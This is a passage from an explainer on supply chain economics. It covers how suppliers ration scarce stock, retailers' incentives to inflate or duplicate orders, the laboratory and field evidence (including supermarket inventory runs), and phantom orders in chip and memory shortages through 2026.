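Under a *truth-inducing rule*, no retailer gains by misstating its need. The uniform rule qualifies because the most a retailer can get depends only on what the others order. If the other two order honestly, A can get up to 40 units, and B and C can each get up to 45. A needs 30, so a larger order would only bring it goods it doesn't want. C needs 70 but gets 45, and ordering more would not raise that limit.

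C would lose nothing in this example by ordering 112. But it has to order before it knows the others' needs, and if those turn out to be small, it will receive whatever it ordered, so ordering what it needs is right in both cases. Cachon and Lariviere proved that the uniform rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every retailer orders what it needs. The lexicographic rule also removes the incentive to exaggerate orders, as long as the ranking doesn't depend on them. If retailers can influence the ranking, for example by calling a request urgent, they have a reason to misstate the information it is based on.

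The rule protects against inflated orders, but not against a retailer that orders under several names. Suppose C opens a second account and orders 35 through each. The supplier now receives orders of 30, 50, 35 and 35, the ceiling falls to 30, and C gets 60 units instead of 45, with the extra 15 coming from B. If B then splits its order into two of 25, the ceiling falls to 24, B and C get 48 each, and A drops to 24. If A also splits its order, into two of 15, deliveries return to 30, 45 and 45, and a retailer can then open a third account.

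C gains nothing by splitting its order under the proportional rule, because two orders of 35 bring 28 each, the same total of 56. Under the linear rule, C loses 5 units by splitting, because the supplier makes a deduction from every account. Retailers gain by merging under this rule. A and B would receive 65 units from a joint order for 80, compared with a total of 60 from separate orders. An allocator that wants to use the uniform rule therefore has to know who controls each account and decide whether a company with ten branches counts once or ten times.

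Retailers may also misstate their needs when they sell to the same customers. In Liu (2012), *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, two retailers share a market, and the price each can charge falls by 1 for every unit either sells. Suppose the larger retailer's price starts at 110 and the smaller one's at 90, and both pay the supplier 10 a unit. They would order 40 and 20 units if supply were unlimited, and the smaller one would earn 20 × (90 − 60 − 10) = 400.

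Now suppose the supply is 66, enough to fill both of these orders. The smaller retailer does better by ordering 33, which pushes total orders above 66. The uniform rule then applies, and each retailer gets 33. The smaller retailer's profit rises to 33 × (90 − 66 − 10) = 462, while the larger one's falls from 1,600 to 1,122. The larger retailer cannot recover the lost units by ordering more, because the rule limits it to half the supply when the smaller one orders half. The smaller retailer profits from creating this shortage because part of its extra stock would otherwise have gone to its competitor.

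The rule a supplier uses to divide scarce stock can also affect the prices shoppers pay. Furuhata, Perrussel and Zhang, in *Mechanism Design for Capacity Allocation under Price Competition*, modeled retailers that undercut each other on price. When supply was smaller than a monopolist would choose to sell, every rule that handed out the whole supply led to the same retail price. When supply was somewhat larger, a rule that strongly favored one retailer made prices higher and less stable.

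### What honest orders cost

The uniform rule gives A everything it needs and C less than two-thirds. Whether that is wasteful depends on what the missing units are worth. Usually the first missing unit costs a retailer little, because it might not have sold that unit anyway, and each further one costs more. Suppose a retailer's loss is half the square of its shortfall, so being 10 units short costs 50 and being 20 short costs 200. With honest orders, the three retailers' combined loss is then 150 under the linear rule, 166 under the proportional rule, 325 under the uniform rule and 450 under the lexicographic rule with C in last place. Under the uniform rule, another unit would be worth about 25 to C, and A would lose very little by giving one up.

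Another formula similar to uniform allocation would not solve this. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere proved that no truth-inducing rule maximizes the retailers' total profit. If C's need rose from 70 to 100, a rule that maximizes total profit would have to give C more units, because they would now earn more there. But the supplier sees only the order. If C needs 70, receives 60 and knows that a larger order would bring more, it will place the larger order. A truth-inducing rule therefore cannot base C's allocation on how far its need exceeds its share, so the supplier cannot use such a rule to send scarce units where they are worth most.

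A profit-maximizing rule reaches the maximum only if it works from true needs, so the proof does not show that such a rule does better in practice. In the example, when C alone exaggerates, the combined loss is 225 under the linear rule and about 239 under the proportional rule, both still below the uniform rule's 325. The comparison could go the other way with different needs or less even exaggeration. According to Liu's review of the two 1999 papers, the uniform rule brings higher profits for retailers and the supply chain where the other rules leave no equilibrium.

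Suppliers have reasons to prefer rules that retailers can manipulate. Liu found that, for a given capacity, the supplier can expect to sell at least as much under rules that always reward a larger order as under the uniform rule. Cachon and Lariviere found that such a rule may also lead the supplier to build more capacity, which helps everyone in a shortage. But that capacity will look far too small compared with the orders. In the example, a supply of 120 covers 80 percent of the real need but only a quarter of the proportional orders in round 3. A supplier that expanded to match those orders would quadruple its capacity to serve a need only 25 percent above its present capacity.

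Carmakers commonly use another approach, *turn-and-earn* allocation, which bases a dealer's share on its past sales instead of its current orders. Dealers can still raise their share by selling more beforehand, as Cachon and Lariviere point out in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999). A dealer may therefore sell too many cars in a slow month to protect its share in a busy one. According to Liu's summary, the supplier gains in their model, but this can come at the expense of the dealers and the supply chain as a whole.

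### How far people inflate their orders

If people behaved as the equilibrium theory assumes, they would place enormous orders during shortages under the proportional rule. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012) tested this in a laboratory in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Participants played two retailers sharing a supplier that divided its capacity in proportion to their orders, and they were paid more for doing better. They ordered more than they needed, but the excess was substantially smaller than in the Nash equilibrium.

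Chen and colleagues explain the gap by bounded rationality. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always find the best. The usual version makes the probability of an order z proportional to e^(profit from z ÷ β). When β is near zero, people nearly always pick the most profitable order, and when it is large, they choose almost at random. They also know that their rivals make mistakes, so a retailer that doesn't expect its rivals to keep raising their orders perfectly and without limit has less reason to raise its own.

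The researchers estimated the model's parameters from the orders and found that it fitted better than several other behavioral theories. As people repeated the game, they became more strategic and came closer to perfect rationality, though they might never reach it. More strategic behavior tends to mean more inflation under this rule, whereas in the beer game practice improved results.

Cui and Zhang offer a rival explanation in *Cognitive hierarchy in capacity allocation games* (2018). They suppose that people differ in how many steps of strategic reasoning they take, and that each person has beliefs about how many steps the others take. The table of rounds roughly illustrates this. If C expects honest orders from A and B, it asks for 112. If it expects them to have made the same calculation, it asks for 156, and one more step takes it to 238. Someone who stops after one or two steps therefore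 exaggerates a good deal, but within limits. Their model also predicts larger orders when there are fewer retailers or the supplier has less capacity.

Some people are more honest than the standard theory predicts, but others inflate their orders when they have nothing to gain from it. Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, found that retailers who did not know their own demand in advance told the truth less often than the theory predicted.

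The same thing happened when Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022) directly compared three allocation rules in *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms in an Integrated Distribution System*. Their question came from a large dairy company in Western Europe that rations its products proportionally, and they ran the experiment at university laboratories in Amsterdam and Tilburg. The central warehouse always distributed its entire stock, so retailers had to absorb any surplus and could sometimes gain by ordering less than they needed. For example, if the warehouse held 100 units and two retailers ordered 40 and 30, the proportional rule would deliver 57 and 43.

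Participants ordered their true demand 45 percent of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10 percent of the time under the proportional and linear rules, according to Gürbüz's account of the results. Departures from true demand were also smaller under the uniform rule, and realized profits were significantly closer to the best attainable. Still, more than half of the orders under the uniform rule differed from true demand, even though ordering true demand was the best policy. Participants who thought a shortage or surplus likely still adjusted their orders to some extent.

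Manipulation didn't help participants under the other two rules either. They believed they were gaining an advantage, but their own profits fell. Many seem to have focused too much on the gap between what they had just ordered and what they received, and too little on whether the delivery covered their demand. The distortions grew as participants saw others exaggerating, but this later growth did little further damage to the division of the stock. The linear example shows how this can happen, since deliveries there don't change when everyone exaggerates equally.

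Gürbüz sees the uniform rule as a cheap improvement for companies like the dairy because it requires no new sales data, but notes that a company might prefer another rule for reasons of fairness, even if that rule lowers average profits. Retailers can judge fairness in several ways, including by equal profits, equal shares of the shortfall or equal fill rates (Spiliotopoulou, 2022). The proportional rule gives all retailers the same fill rate if they order honestly. The uniform rule would fill all of A's need and 64 percent of C's, which C could reasonably resent, especially if it is the supplier's largest customer.

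### Charging for the order itself

Under the rules so far, a retailer pays only for what it receives, so the part of an order that the supplier cuts costs nothing. Bakal and colleagues instead make retailers pay for their whole order in advance, and the supplier later refunds the undelivered part without interest. The lost interest is a small cost, but it is enough to give the game an equilibrium when supply is short.

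In one of their examples, two retailers each expect to sell about 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20. A unit costs 20, a missed sale costs 90, and prepayment costs 2 in interest for every unit ordered. Each retailer would like about 114 units, but the supplier has only 200 to divide between them. If both place the same order, each receives 100. One more unit would then have a 50 percent chance of preventing a missed sale, so it is worth 0.5 × 90 − 20 = 25.

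When both retailers are ordering z units, one of them can add a unit to its order and receive about 50 ÷ z of a unit more. It stops adding when the gain no longer covers the interest:

25 × 50 ÷ z = 2, so z = 625

Each retailer therefore orders 625 units to receive 100. The prepayment stops the escalation, but only once orders are more than six times deliveries. By the same formula, each order is 1,250 divided by the cost of ordering a unit. A charge of 5 would reduce it to 250, and a charge of 12.50 would reduce it to 100, at which point the two orders together match the supply. In this example, the charge that ends inflation is more than 60 percent of the purchase price. Customers might accept that from a supplier they cannot replace, but they would probably buy elsewhere if they could.

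Rong, Snyder and Shen (2017), in *Bullwhip and reverse bullwhip effects under the rationing game*, studied retailers ordering from an unreliable supplier. When the supplier shared information about its capacity and charged retailers to reserve it, an equilibrium always existed. The bullwhip effect was stronger when the reservation payment was smaller or when a missed sale cost more.

### When news of a shortage makes it worse

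Under the proportional rule, suppliers can raise retailers' costs by being open about what they have in stock, though they are often advised to do so. Bakal and colleagues compared retailers that knew the exact supply with retailers that had only an estimate. The table shows their results for the two retailers in the example above.

| True supply | Average supply the retailers expected | Each order without the news | Each order when both know | Change in each retailer's cost |
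|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 200 | 498 | 114 | −22.0% |
| 240 | 240 | 119 | 114 | −0.6% |
| 200 | 200 | 498 | 625 | +6.8% |
| 200 | 240 | 119 | 625 | +34.3% |

In the last row, the retailers expected enough stock for both and ordered roughly what they needed. When they learned there was a shortage, they ordered more than five times as much. They received 100 units each either way, so apart from their orders, only the interest they paid changed. In the first row, the retailers had wrongly feared a shortage, and they stopped competing for stock once they learned there was enough for both.

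A retailer that knows more than its rival about supply has an incentive to tell the rival when supply is ample and to hide a shortage. When both retailers had expected a supply of 240 units and only one learned that it was 200, the informed retailer ordered 148 and received 111, while the other ordered 119 and received 89. Across all the cases of this kind that Bakal and colleagues calculated, telling the rival would have raised the informed retailer's cost by 25 percent on average, and by as much as 41 percent. When supply was ample and the rival feared a shortage, sharing the news lowered the informed retailer's cost by an average of 10 percent.

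These results depend on the allocation rule. Under the uniform rule, a retailer with its own market should order what it needs however much stock the supplier has, so the supplier could publish its stock without prompting retailers to inflate their orders. A supplier that plans to disclose shortages would do well to change its rule first.

### Letting retailers trade afterwards

Retailers might worry less about having their orders cut if they could transfer stock between themselves afterwards. In *transshipment*, a retailer with unsold stock sends it to one that has run out, at a price set in advance. Lee and Park (2016), in *Inventory and transshipment decisions in the rationing game under capacity uncertainty*, added transshipment to a game with two retailers and the proportional rule. The retailers generally still inflated their orders, but the inflation could disappear when the shortage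 was small and the transfer price low.

A low transfer price reduces the incentive to inflate orders in two ways. A retailer that runs out can buy its neighbor's surplus cheaply, and one that has ordered too much earns little by selling the excess. A high price gives retailers a new reason to inflate their orders, because they can speculate on surplus stock. If the price is too low, though, neither retailer may want to carry stock that the other can claim for almost nothing. Lee and Park looked for transfer prices that would lead both retailers to place the orders with the highest joint profit. Even with two identical retailers, such prices existed under a narrower range of conditions in the rationing game than without it.

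## A supermarket chain whose stores draw on one supply

The rationing game has a single round of orders. When supplies run low, shops that reorder every day can also order before the others do. Bray and colleagues found this behavior at the 73 Chinese supermarkets described earlier, which share one distribution center. They call it an *inventory run*, after the bank runs in which depositors withdraw their savings because they fear the bank will soon have no money left.

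### How the stores order

Every morning the chain's computer system recommended an order to each store for each product, based on recent sales, the season and similar factors. Its formula did not account for how much the distribution center had left. A few hours later, the employees in charge of each category saw the recommendations alongside the center's stock levels and changed about 10 percent of the recommendations. Deliveries usually arrived the next day.

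The center filled orders first come, first served, nearly always in full or not at all. Under this form of the lexicographic rule, stores had no reason to inflate their orders but could still gain by ordering early.

The data cover 1,370 days, from April 2011 to December 2014, and 123 items such as shampoo, toilet paper and cooking oil. Not every store sold every item, so the data include 3,251 store-item pairs and 3.6 million daily observations. About 14 months of order and shipment records are missing because a spreadsheet was lost. Bray and colleagues left out items that stores seldom ordered, so their results apply to goods that sell fairly steadily.

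### Why a store joins a run

Their theoretical model has many identical stores selling one product that will go out of fashion at an unknown time. The stores draw on a center that receives no more of the product. Deliveries are instant, and each store can see the center's stock but not the other stores'. Suppose there are 73 stores and each expects an average of four more customers before the product goes out of fashion. A lost sale costs 1, and so does a pack left over at the end.

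A store that could never reorder would stock three packs, because the third has a 51 percent chance of selling and the fourth only 41 percent. As long as the center has plenty, each store needs only one pack, because it can replace a sold pack immediately.

| Event | Packs ordered | Packs left at the center |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with one pack in each store | 0 | 149 |
| One store sells a pack | 1 | 148 |
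| Another store sells a pack | 1 | 147 |
| A third store sells a pack | 1 | 146 |
| All 73 stores order two extra packs | 146 | 0 |

At 146 packs, the center has exactly enough to raise every store from one pack to three. No store has to hurry until the stock falls to that level, after which a store that waits may lose its share to the others. The third sale therefore sets off orders for 147 packs, although the rate at which customers buy hasn't changed.

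If one store stayed out of the run, two packs would remain at the center, and the other 72 stores would use them to replace packs they had sold. The store would gain by leaving them there only if the product went out of fashion before the next sale anywhere in the chain. The chance of that is 1 in 293, so the store does better to take both packs immediately. With only ten stores, the chance would be 1 in 41 and waiting would cost slightly less, so a run of this kind occurs only when many stores compete for the stock.

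All the stores end up worse off. The formulas in Bray and colleagues' appendix give each store in this example an expected cost of about 3.1 with the run, compared with 2.5 if every store had kept replacing its sales one pack at a time. Packs that could have gone to whichever store had customers are now spread over 73 shelves.

Real stores did not empty the center instantly, so in their data analysis Bray and colleagues defined a run as any increase in the rate of orders in response to low stock at the center.

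### Separating runs from ordinary demand

The center normally filled 95 percent of orders, but only 36 percent when its stock of an item was in the lowest tenth of its range. Half of the shortages lasted at least five days. Employees could anticipate them because the center's stock usually fell steadily. When stock was in that lowest tenth, the chance that a store ordered the item on a given day rose by about a third, from 9.6 to 12.8 percent. The pattern held at 60 of the 61 stores with enough data to check.

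This comparison alone does not prove that stores were running on the center. A burst of demand would both drain the center and lead stores to order more. Bray and colleagues therefore ran 16 regressions, all of which took account of how much the store itself had in stock. Depending on the version, they also adjusted for:

- lasting differences between stores, items and months
- sales that day and over the previous week, both at the store and across the chain
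- prices and discounts
- sales and prices in the following week, as a stand-in for what employees could forecast.

In every version, stores were 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points more likely to order when the center was nearly empty. The gap reached 7.3 points for the items that ran short most often, but was never more than 1.4 points for those that ran short least often. One would expect this pattern if employees were reacting to the risk of a shortage.

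Repeat orders could also have produced a false result, because a store that gets nothing on Monday may simply order again on Tuesday, which would make orders more frequent during a shortage. The researchers therefore dropped days on which the store had also ordered the day before, and got similar results when they included those days.

The researchers also interviewed the managers of two stores in Shanghai. Both said that their employees placed orders when the center ran low, and both assumed that other stores did the same. They didn't consider this antisocial and thought it would be negligent not to watch the center's stock. Two managers are a small sample, but their explanation fits the regressions, and neither could think of another reason for the pattern once demand was taken into account.

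### How much of the bullwhip comes from runs

The regressions show that stores ordered earlier in a shortage, but not how much this added to the swings in orders. To estimate that, Bray and colleagues built a model of a store that tries to minimize its own long-run costs. Each day the store decides how much to order based on its own stock, the center's stock and expected demand. It weighs the cost of lost sales against the costs of storing goods and unpacking a delivery.

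The researchers then estimated the costs that best explained the orders for each item. On average, losing one sale was as costly as storing a unit for about 48 days, and receiving a delivery was as costly as losing 27 sales. The second figure is plausible, though it seems high, because a shopper who cannot find one brand of toilet paper will usually buy another. The high cost of deliveries relative to lost sales also explains why stores prefer a few large deliveries to many small ones.

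The next simulation kept the stores' costs the same but hid the center's stock from them. Each store assumed that the center would fill a constant share of its orders, the long-run average, which was 80 percent for one brand of sesame oil. Stores still reacted to demand and ordered in batches, but they had no warning of a shortage and so could not rush to order ahead of it. The table shows how much higher the bullwhip ratio was when stores could see the stock.

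| Bullwhip measure | One item at one store | One item across all stores |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments compared with sales | +6.2% | +7.5% |
| Orders compared with demand | +10.6% | +19.4% |

The increases are larger for orders than for shipments because the center could not fill many of the orders stores placed during a run. They are also larger for all stores combined than for individual stores, because everyone was watching the same number and tended to order at the same time.

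Bray and colleagues summarize the effect as about one-tenth of the bullwhip. Their ratios use standard deviations, but the bullwhip is usually defined with variances. Measured that way, the same four increases would be 13, 16, 22 and 43 percent, and the problem would look considerably more serious.

Either way, most of the bullwhip had other causes. For a typical item at a single store, the standard deviation of orders was 4.9 times that of demand, and without runs it would still have been about 4.4 times. Order batching accounts for most of this. One store usually sold zero to two packs of a strawberry milkshake a day, but its deliveries came in multiples of nine. It received nothing on most days and 45 packs on some.

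The estimate of one-tenth depends heavily on how stores would order if they could not see the center's stock. The simulated stores never learn from experience. Real employees would notice that Monday's order had not arrived, and since half of the shortages lasted five days or more, they could expect the shortage to continue on Tuesday. Some would stock up as soon as the center could deliver again, so hiding the stock would probably reduce the bullwhip effect less in practice than in the simulation.

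The model also treats every early order as a calculated response to costs. The beer game gives some reason to doubt this, since its players stockpiled even when no rival could take their beer. If some store employees were acting out of fear, costs estimated from their orders are less reliable for predicting what they would do with less information.

### Ownership, ranking and who decides

Runs occurred even though one company owned all the stores, so common ownership is not enough to prevent them. The study had no group of stores with a different bonus scheme, so it cannot show whether basing employees' bonuses on the performance of the whole chain, instead of on their own shelves, would have prevented the runs. Beer-game teams over-ordered even when they were competing for a team prize.

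Ranking the stores would not have helped either, because employees who stock up ahead of a shortage are truthfully reporting what they want. In the example with 73 stores, the ranking makes no difference, since the center has enough for every store to take its two extra packs. A supplier can therefore expect less from a truth-inducing rule when customers reorder often and can store what they buy.

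Bray and colleagues recommend what they call *inventory blinding*, in which the company stops showing stores the center's stock but still lets them decide what to order. This should cost little. Batching causes far more of the bullwhip, but they consider it unavoidable as long as deliveries cost money.

Still, their simulation measured swings in orders, and they did not report whether hiding stock levels would save money or keep more shelves full. Hiding them could sometimes do harm, because an employee who knows the center is out of one shampoo can order another before customers find an empty shelf.

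The company could also have changed who decides. It could have sent the computer's recommendations unchanged. These already ignored the center's stock, so this would have prevented employees from starting a run, but without using whatever they knew about local demand. Alternatively, the company could have let the center hold back goods from well-stocked stores during a shortage. The center's staff could see how much each store had on its shelves, but they generally ignored this and served whoever had ordered first. Bray and colleagues tested neither change.

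### Evidence from other suppliers

Earlier field studies of ration gaming reached different conclusions. According to Bray and colleagues, Lai studied a Spanish supermarket chain in 2005 and concluded that it was unlikely to matter much there. Fransoo and Wouters reported in 2000 that ration gaming was a major problem in a food supply chain, but they could not separate it from order batching. The effect may therefore differ a good deal between companies, and one estimate from Shanghai is not enough to show what is typical.

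Three of the four researchers published a second study, *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects* (Yao, Duan and Huo, 2021), using data from April to October 2011 on 71 stores and one distribution center, probably in the same chain. They did not estimate the effect of runs, but they found that the stores generally ordered on different days, so a large order from one store often coincided with small orders from others. For the average item, the variance of daily orders was 8.3 times that of demand at a single store, but 4.1 times for all stores combined. When they used weekly totals, the combined ratio fell to 0.9, which means there was no bullwhip effect. The center's supply chain manager had told them that the company never worried about the bullwhip effect.

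This does not contradict the earlier result, because orders can be unrelated in normal weeks and still rise together when the center runs low. Shortages made up only about a tenth of the observations in the earlier study, and Yao and colleagues did not examine them separately. Their results suggest that a company that watched only its total weekly orders could easily overlook runs.

Separate firms may not respond to a supplier's record the way these stores responded to a temporary shortage. *The Impact of Supplier Inventory Service Level on Retailer Demand* (Craig, DeHoratius and Raman, 2016) analyzes a field experiment at the fashion company Hugo Boss, in which retailers ordered substantially more when the company had filled more of their past orders. Both reactions are plausible because a reliable supplier wins business over time, while a sudden risk of running out leads buyers to order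 early.

A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence of runs. In *Perceived scarcity and its effect on online demand* (Schiffels and Jost, 2026), 80 participants bought from a supplier over 50 periods. When the supplier often ran out, orders rose by up to 58 percent if it restocked at fixed intervals and by up to 38 percent if it monitored its stock continuously. Most participants stocked up one period before they expected a shortage. Orders peaked while the supplier still had more than an average period's demand in stock, and fell once little was left. A supplier that looks for a run only when its stock is nearly gone may therefore be too late. Participants could see the supplier's stock, so the experiment does not show whether hiding it would have kept orders steady.

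## Chip shortages and duplicate orders

Unlike the supermarkets, which could order only from their own distribution center, a computer maker that runs short of chips can usually try several suppliers or distributors. In much of the electronics industry it can also cancel an order without penalty, so it can order the same chips from two sellers, keep whichever arrive first and cancel the rest. A *phantom order* is one that the buyer intends to cancel once another supplier delivers.

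Phantom orders can do lasting damage because chipmakers, unlike the distribution center, respond to a long order book by building factories.

### How a 10 percent shortfall doubles the orders

Suppose computer makers need 100 chips a month and two suppliers can make 45 each. The buyers normally split their orders evenly, so each supplier receives orders for 50 and falls 5 short. As delivery times lengthen, the buyers start to order all 100 chips from each supplier. Whenever one supplier delivers a chip, the buyer cancels the matching order at the other.

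| Each supplier, per month | Orders split | Orders duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| New orders | 50 | 100 |
| Deliveries | 45 | 45 |
| Cancellations | 0 | 45 |
| Growth of the backlog | 5 | 10 |
| New orders beyond capacity | 5 | 55 |

After six months of duplicate orders, each supplier has a backlog of the same 60 chips. A supplier that mistakes its new orders for real demand will want to add capacity for 55 chips a month, although 5 would be enough.

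Suppose the suppliers are more cautious and each expands to 60 chips a month. Together they make 20 more than the computer makers' constant need of 100 a month, which clears the backlog in three months. The computer makers then have no reason to order twice, so each supplier's monthly orders drop from 100 to 50 and a sixth of its capacity goes unused.

### Why a shortage can feed itself

Gonçalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate To Great Bubbles?*, describes four ways in which buyers' reactions to a shortage make it worse:

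- **Ordering ahead.** A buyer that waits two weeks for deliveries keeps two weeks' worth of goods on order. If the wait grows to four weeks, it needs four weeks' worth, and the extra orders lengthen the wait again.
- **Ordering defensively.** Buyers inflate their orders to offset the cuts they expect, as in the rationing game, and the cuts get deeper.
- **Holding more stock because deliveries are slow.** The buyer needs a larger safety stock to cover a longer wait, and has to order more to build it.
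- **Holding more stock because deliveries are unreliable.** This also adds to the backlog and makes deliveries less reliable still.

New capacity counteracts all four, but it takes time to build. Once it arrives, the same reactions run in reverse. As waits get shorter, buyers keep less on order, which shortens the waits further, so orders can collapse quickly.

Gonçalves put only the first reaction, ordering ahead, into a mathematical model. The model has one supplier and treats all buyers as one, so it does not represent duplicate orders at rival suppliers. It tests whether ordering ahead is enough to produce a boom and a bust. While the supplier works at full capacity and nobody cancels, the backlog changes like this:

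change in backlog = demand − capacity + (backlog buyers want − actual backlog) ÷ adjustment time

Buyers want a backlog equal to their demand multiplied by the delay they plan for. Gonçalves assumes that they distrust the supplier's quoted delay and add a margin to it. Suppose demand and capacity are both 4,000 units a month and the backlog is 8,000 units, so the quoted delay is two months. Buyers who add 5 percent plan for 2.1 months and want 8,400 units on order. They order another 400 units, even though the supplier can now meet customer demand. The extra orders lengthen the quoted delay, and buyers add 5 percent to the new figure.

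In one simulation, demand was 10 percent above capacity for six months and then 10 percent below it for six months, which gave the supplier just enough time to make up the shortfall. When buyers accepted the quoted delay, the backlog returned to normal. When they added even 5 percent to the quoted delay, the backlog fell during the slack months but then climbed until buyers stopped reacting to further delays, which Gonçalves assumed would happen at 7.5 months. The supplier then had a permanent backlog of 30,000 units. This result depends on buyers never learning that their margin is unnecessary and never switching suppliers, so it is best read as a warning about how such margins can sustain a backlog.

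In the next simulations the supplier could expand, and demand rose by 10 percent for one year. The outcome depended heavily on how buyers reacted to delays.

| Delay buyers plan for when the supplier quotes six months | Peak backlog | Rise in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Somewhat above normal | 5% |
| 7.5 months | About 4 times normal | More than 30% |
| 10 months | About 7 times normal | More than 65% |

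In the middle case, capacity was still above normal three years after demand had fallen back. Gonçalves suggests that buyers add larger margins where they compete harder with one another.

Suppliers that could build faster had smaller bubbles and less excess capacity at the end, though the backlog still doubled in the fastest case. Bubbles were also smaller when buyers learned about longer delays up to two months late, because the supplier had time to catch up before they reacted. Hiding stock levels had a similar effect in the supermarket simulation.

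A supplier that suspects inflated orders doesn't know the true demand, so it can't tell how much to cut them. Gonçalves also argues that buyers who receive less will respond by ordering more.

### Mistaking cancelled duplicates for lost customers

Duplicate orders mislead a supplier about both demand and its customers' patience. Armony and Plambeck, in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (2005), modeled a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. When one distributor is out of stock, a customer sometimes tries the other, and orders from both if neither has stock. The customer cancels the remaining order when one arrives, or cancels both if the wait becomes too long.

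A manufacturer that doesn't know about the duplicates counts both orders as demand. In the long run its estimate is:

estimated demand = true demand × (1 + share of customers willing to duplicate × share of time both distributors are out of stock)

If half the customers are willing to place duplicate orders and both distributors are out of stock 40 percent of the time, estimated demand is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 times true demand.

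The manufacturer also mistakes each cancelled duplicate for a customer who gave up waiting. The error in its estimated cancellation rate equals its output times the share of time when duplicates are open, divided by the average number of waiting orders. In the earlier example, the two chip suppliers deliver 90 chips a month and have 120 orders waiting after six months, all of them duplicated. Buyers therefore cancel 90 ÷ 120, or 75 percent, of the waiting orders every month, although none of the buyers has given up. A manufacturer that thinks delays drive away that many customers will greatly overestimate the value of extra capacity.

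These two errors lead manufacturers to build too much capacity in the long run, but Armony and Plambeck found that a manufacturer can also build too little in the short run. Customers who order from both distributors effectively pool the two supplies, which changes how many sales an extra unit of capacity saves. When capacity is scarce and expensive, an extra unit saves more sales than the manufacturer realizes. A manufacturer that starts with ample capacity also receives few duplicate orders to inflate its estimate of demand. But in their numerical experiments, the manufacturer ended up with too much capacity as it repeatedly re-estimated demand and adjusted.

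They propose looking at who the final customers are. A manufacturer that sees two orders from the same customer at about the same time can pair them and count the need once.

### Three earlier shortages

Gonçalves reports that during the processor shortage of 1995, computer makers such as Dell, Compaq and HP placed multiple orders to improve their chances of getting chips from Intel and AMD. The suppliers mistook the extra orders for growth in demand, so they ran overtime and built capacity. When supply caught up, the extra orders disappeared, and the suppliers were left with large stocks and idle capacity. Gonçalves gives no figures for the duplicate orders, so the episode illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how large it was.

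The losses are better documented for Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The trade magazine MHL News reports that in April 2001 Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of excess inventory and cut 8,500 jobs, and that its quarterly loss was $2.7 billion. Customers and resellers, tired of long waits, had begun to place duplicate orders with several distributors. Cisco stockpiled components, hired workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy parts. Its managers had detailed real-time sales data but did not allow for the duplicates.

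The technology industry was also entering a slump, so some of the inventory would have become surplus anyway. Armony and Plambeck conclude that the downturn was not the only cause, and Plambeck told MHL News that Cisco would have lost much less if it had recognized the double orders. Their model makes that plausible, but Plambeck also called the model "not very realistic", and it cannot show how much of the $2.2 billion came from duplicates.

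The shortage of 2020 to 2022 involved hoarding as well as overbooking. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* (2026) reports that people bought computers to work from home during the pandemic, and that manufacturers ordered more memory than they needed and stockpiled it. Memory makers expanded, but when computer sales weakened, the manufacturers used up their stockpiles before buying again. By the end of 2022 memory sales had fallen by almost a third, and Samsung and SK hynix cut production. Part of that fall would have happened without any stockpiles, because people who had just bought a laptop did not need another.

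### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The current shortage began when memory makers moved production toward high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips used with AI processors, just as demand for ordinary memory rose. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* (2025) cites figures from the research firm TrendForce showing that suppliers' stocks of DRAM, the main memory in computers and phones, fell from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks by October 2025. New factories for conventional chips would not open until 2027 or 2028. With long waits, slow expansion and several competing suppliers, one would expect buyers to place phantom orders.

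There is good evidence that some buyers ordered early or bought more than they could use at once. In March 2025, SK hynix's head of sales told shareholders that customers had brought orders forward, though this was because of tariffs rather than a shortage (Reuters, *SK Hynix says some customers brought forward orders ahead of US tariffs*). Later that year, a trader in Beijing told Reuters that she had hoarded 20,000 memory chips because she expected prices to rise.

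The evidence for double ordering is weaker. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), citing unnamed sources in Nikkei Asia, reports that in January 2026 the three companies were asking buyers to name their end customers and order quantities to prevent overbooking. This suggests that the makers suspected inflated orders, but the report doesn't estimate how many they found. The analyst Stacy Rasgon told Tom's Hardware that customers start hoarding and double-ordering when supplies are tight, which makes demand look larger than it is. His description of the industry is informed, but it doesn't measure how much double ordering occurs.

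Some requests contain no usable information about how much the buyer needs. According to two people briefed on the talks, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each told Micron in October 2025 that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price.

SK hynix said on its October 2026 earnings call that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Samsung had already sold all its HBM output for 2027 and was still receiving requests for more, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). If buyers ask both companies for everything they need, some of these requests are duplicates, and the total could be far too high even if neither company is exaggerating.

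But much of the shortage is probably real. Some customers have switched to HBM with fewer layers to spread a limited supply over more AI processors, and a company would be unlikely to redesign its product because of orders it planned to cancel. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix also described the purchases still under negotiation as very likely to go ahead, although a supplier has an interest in telling investors so.

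By late November 2026, some customers were cutting their orders and memory prices were rising more slowly. *다시 불거진 메모리 고점론…수요는 견조, 인프라가 발목* (심, 2026) attributes the cuts to weaker AI demand, a shortage of graphics processors, late data centers and a lack of electricity. A supplier cannot tell from the drop in orders alone whether customers are postponing real purchases because they cannot power their new data centers or cancelling phantom orders. It is too early to call this the end of a bubble, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

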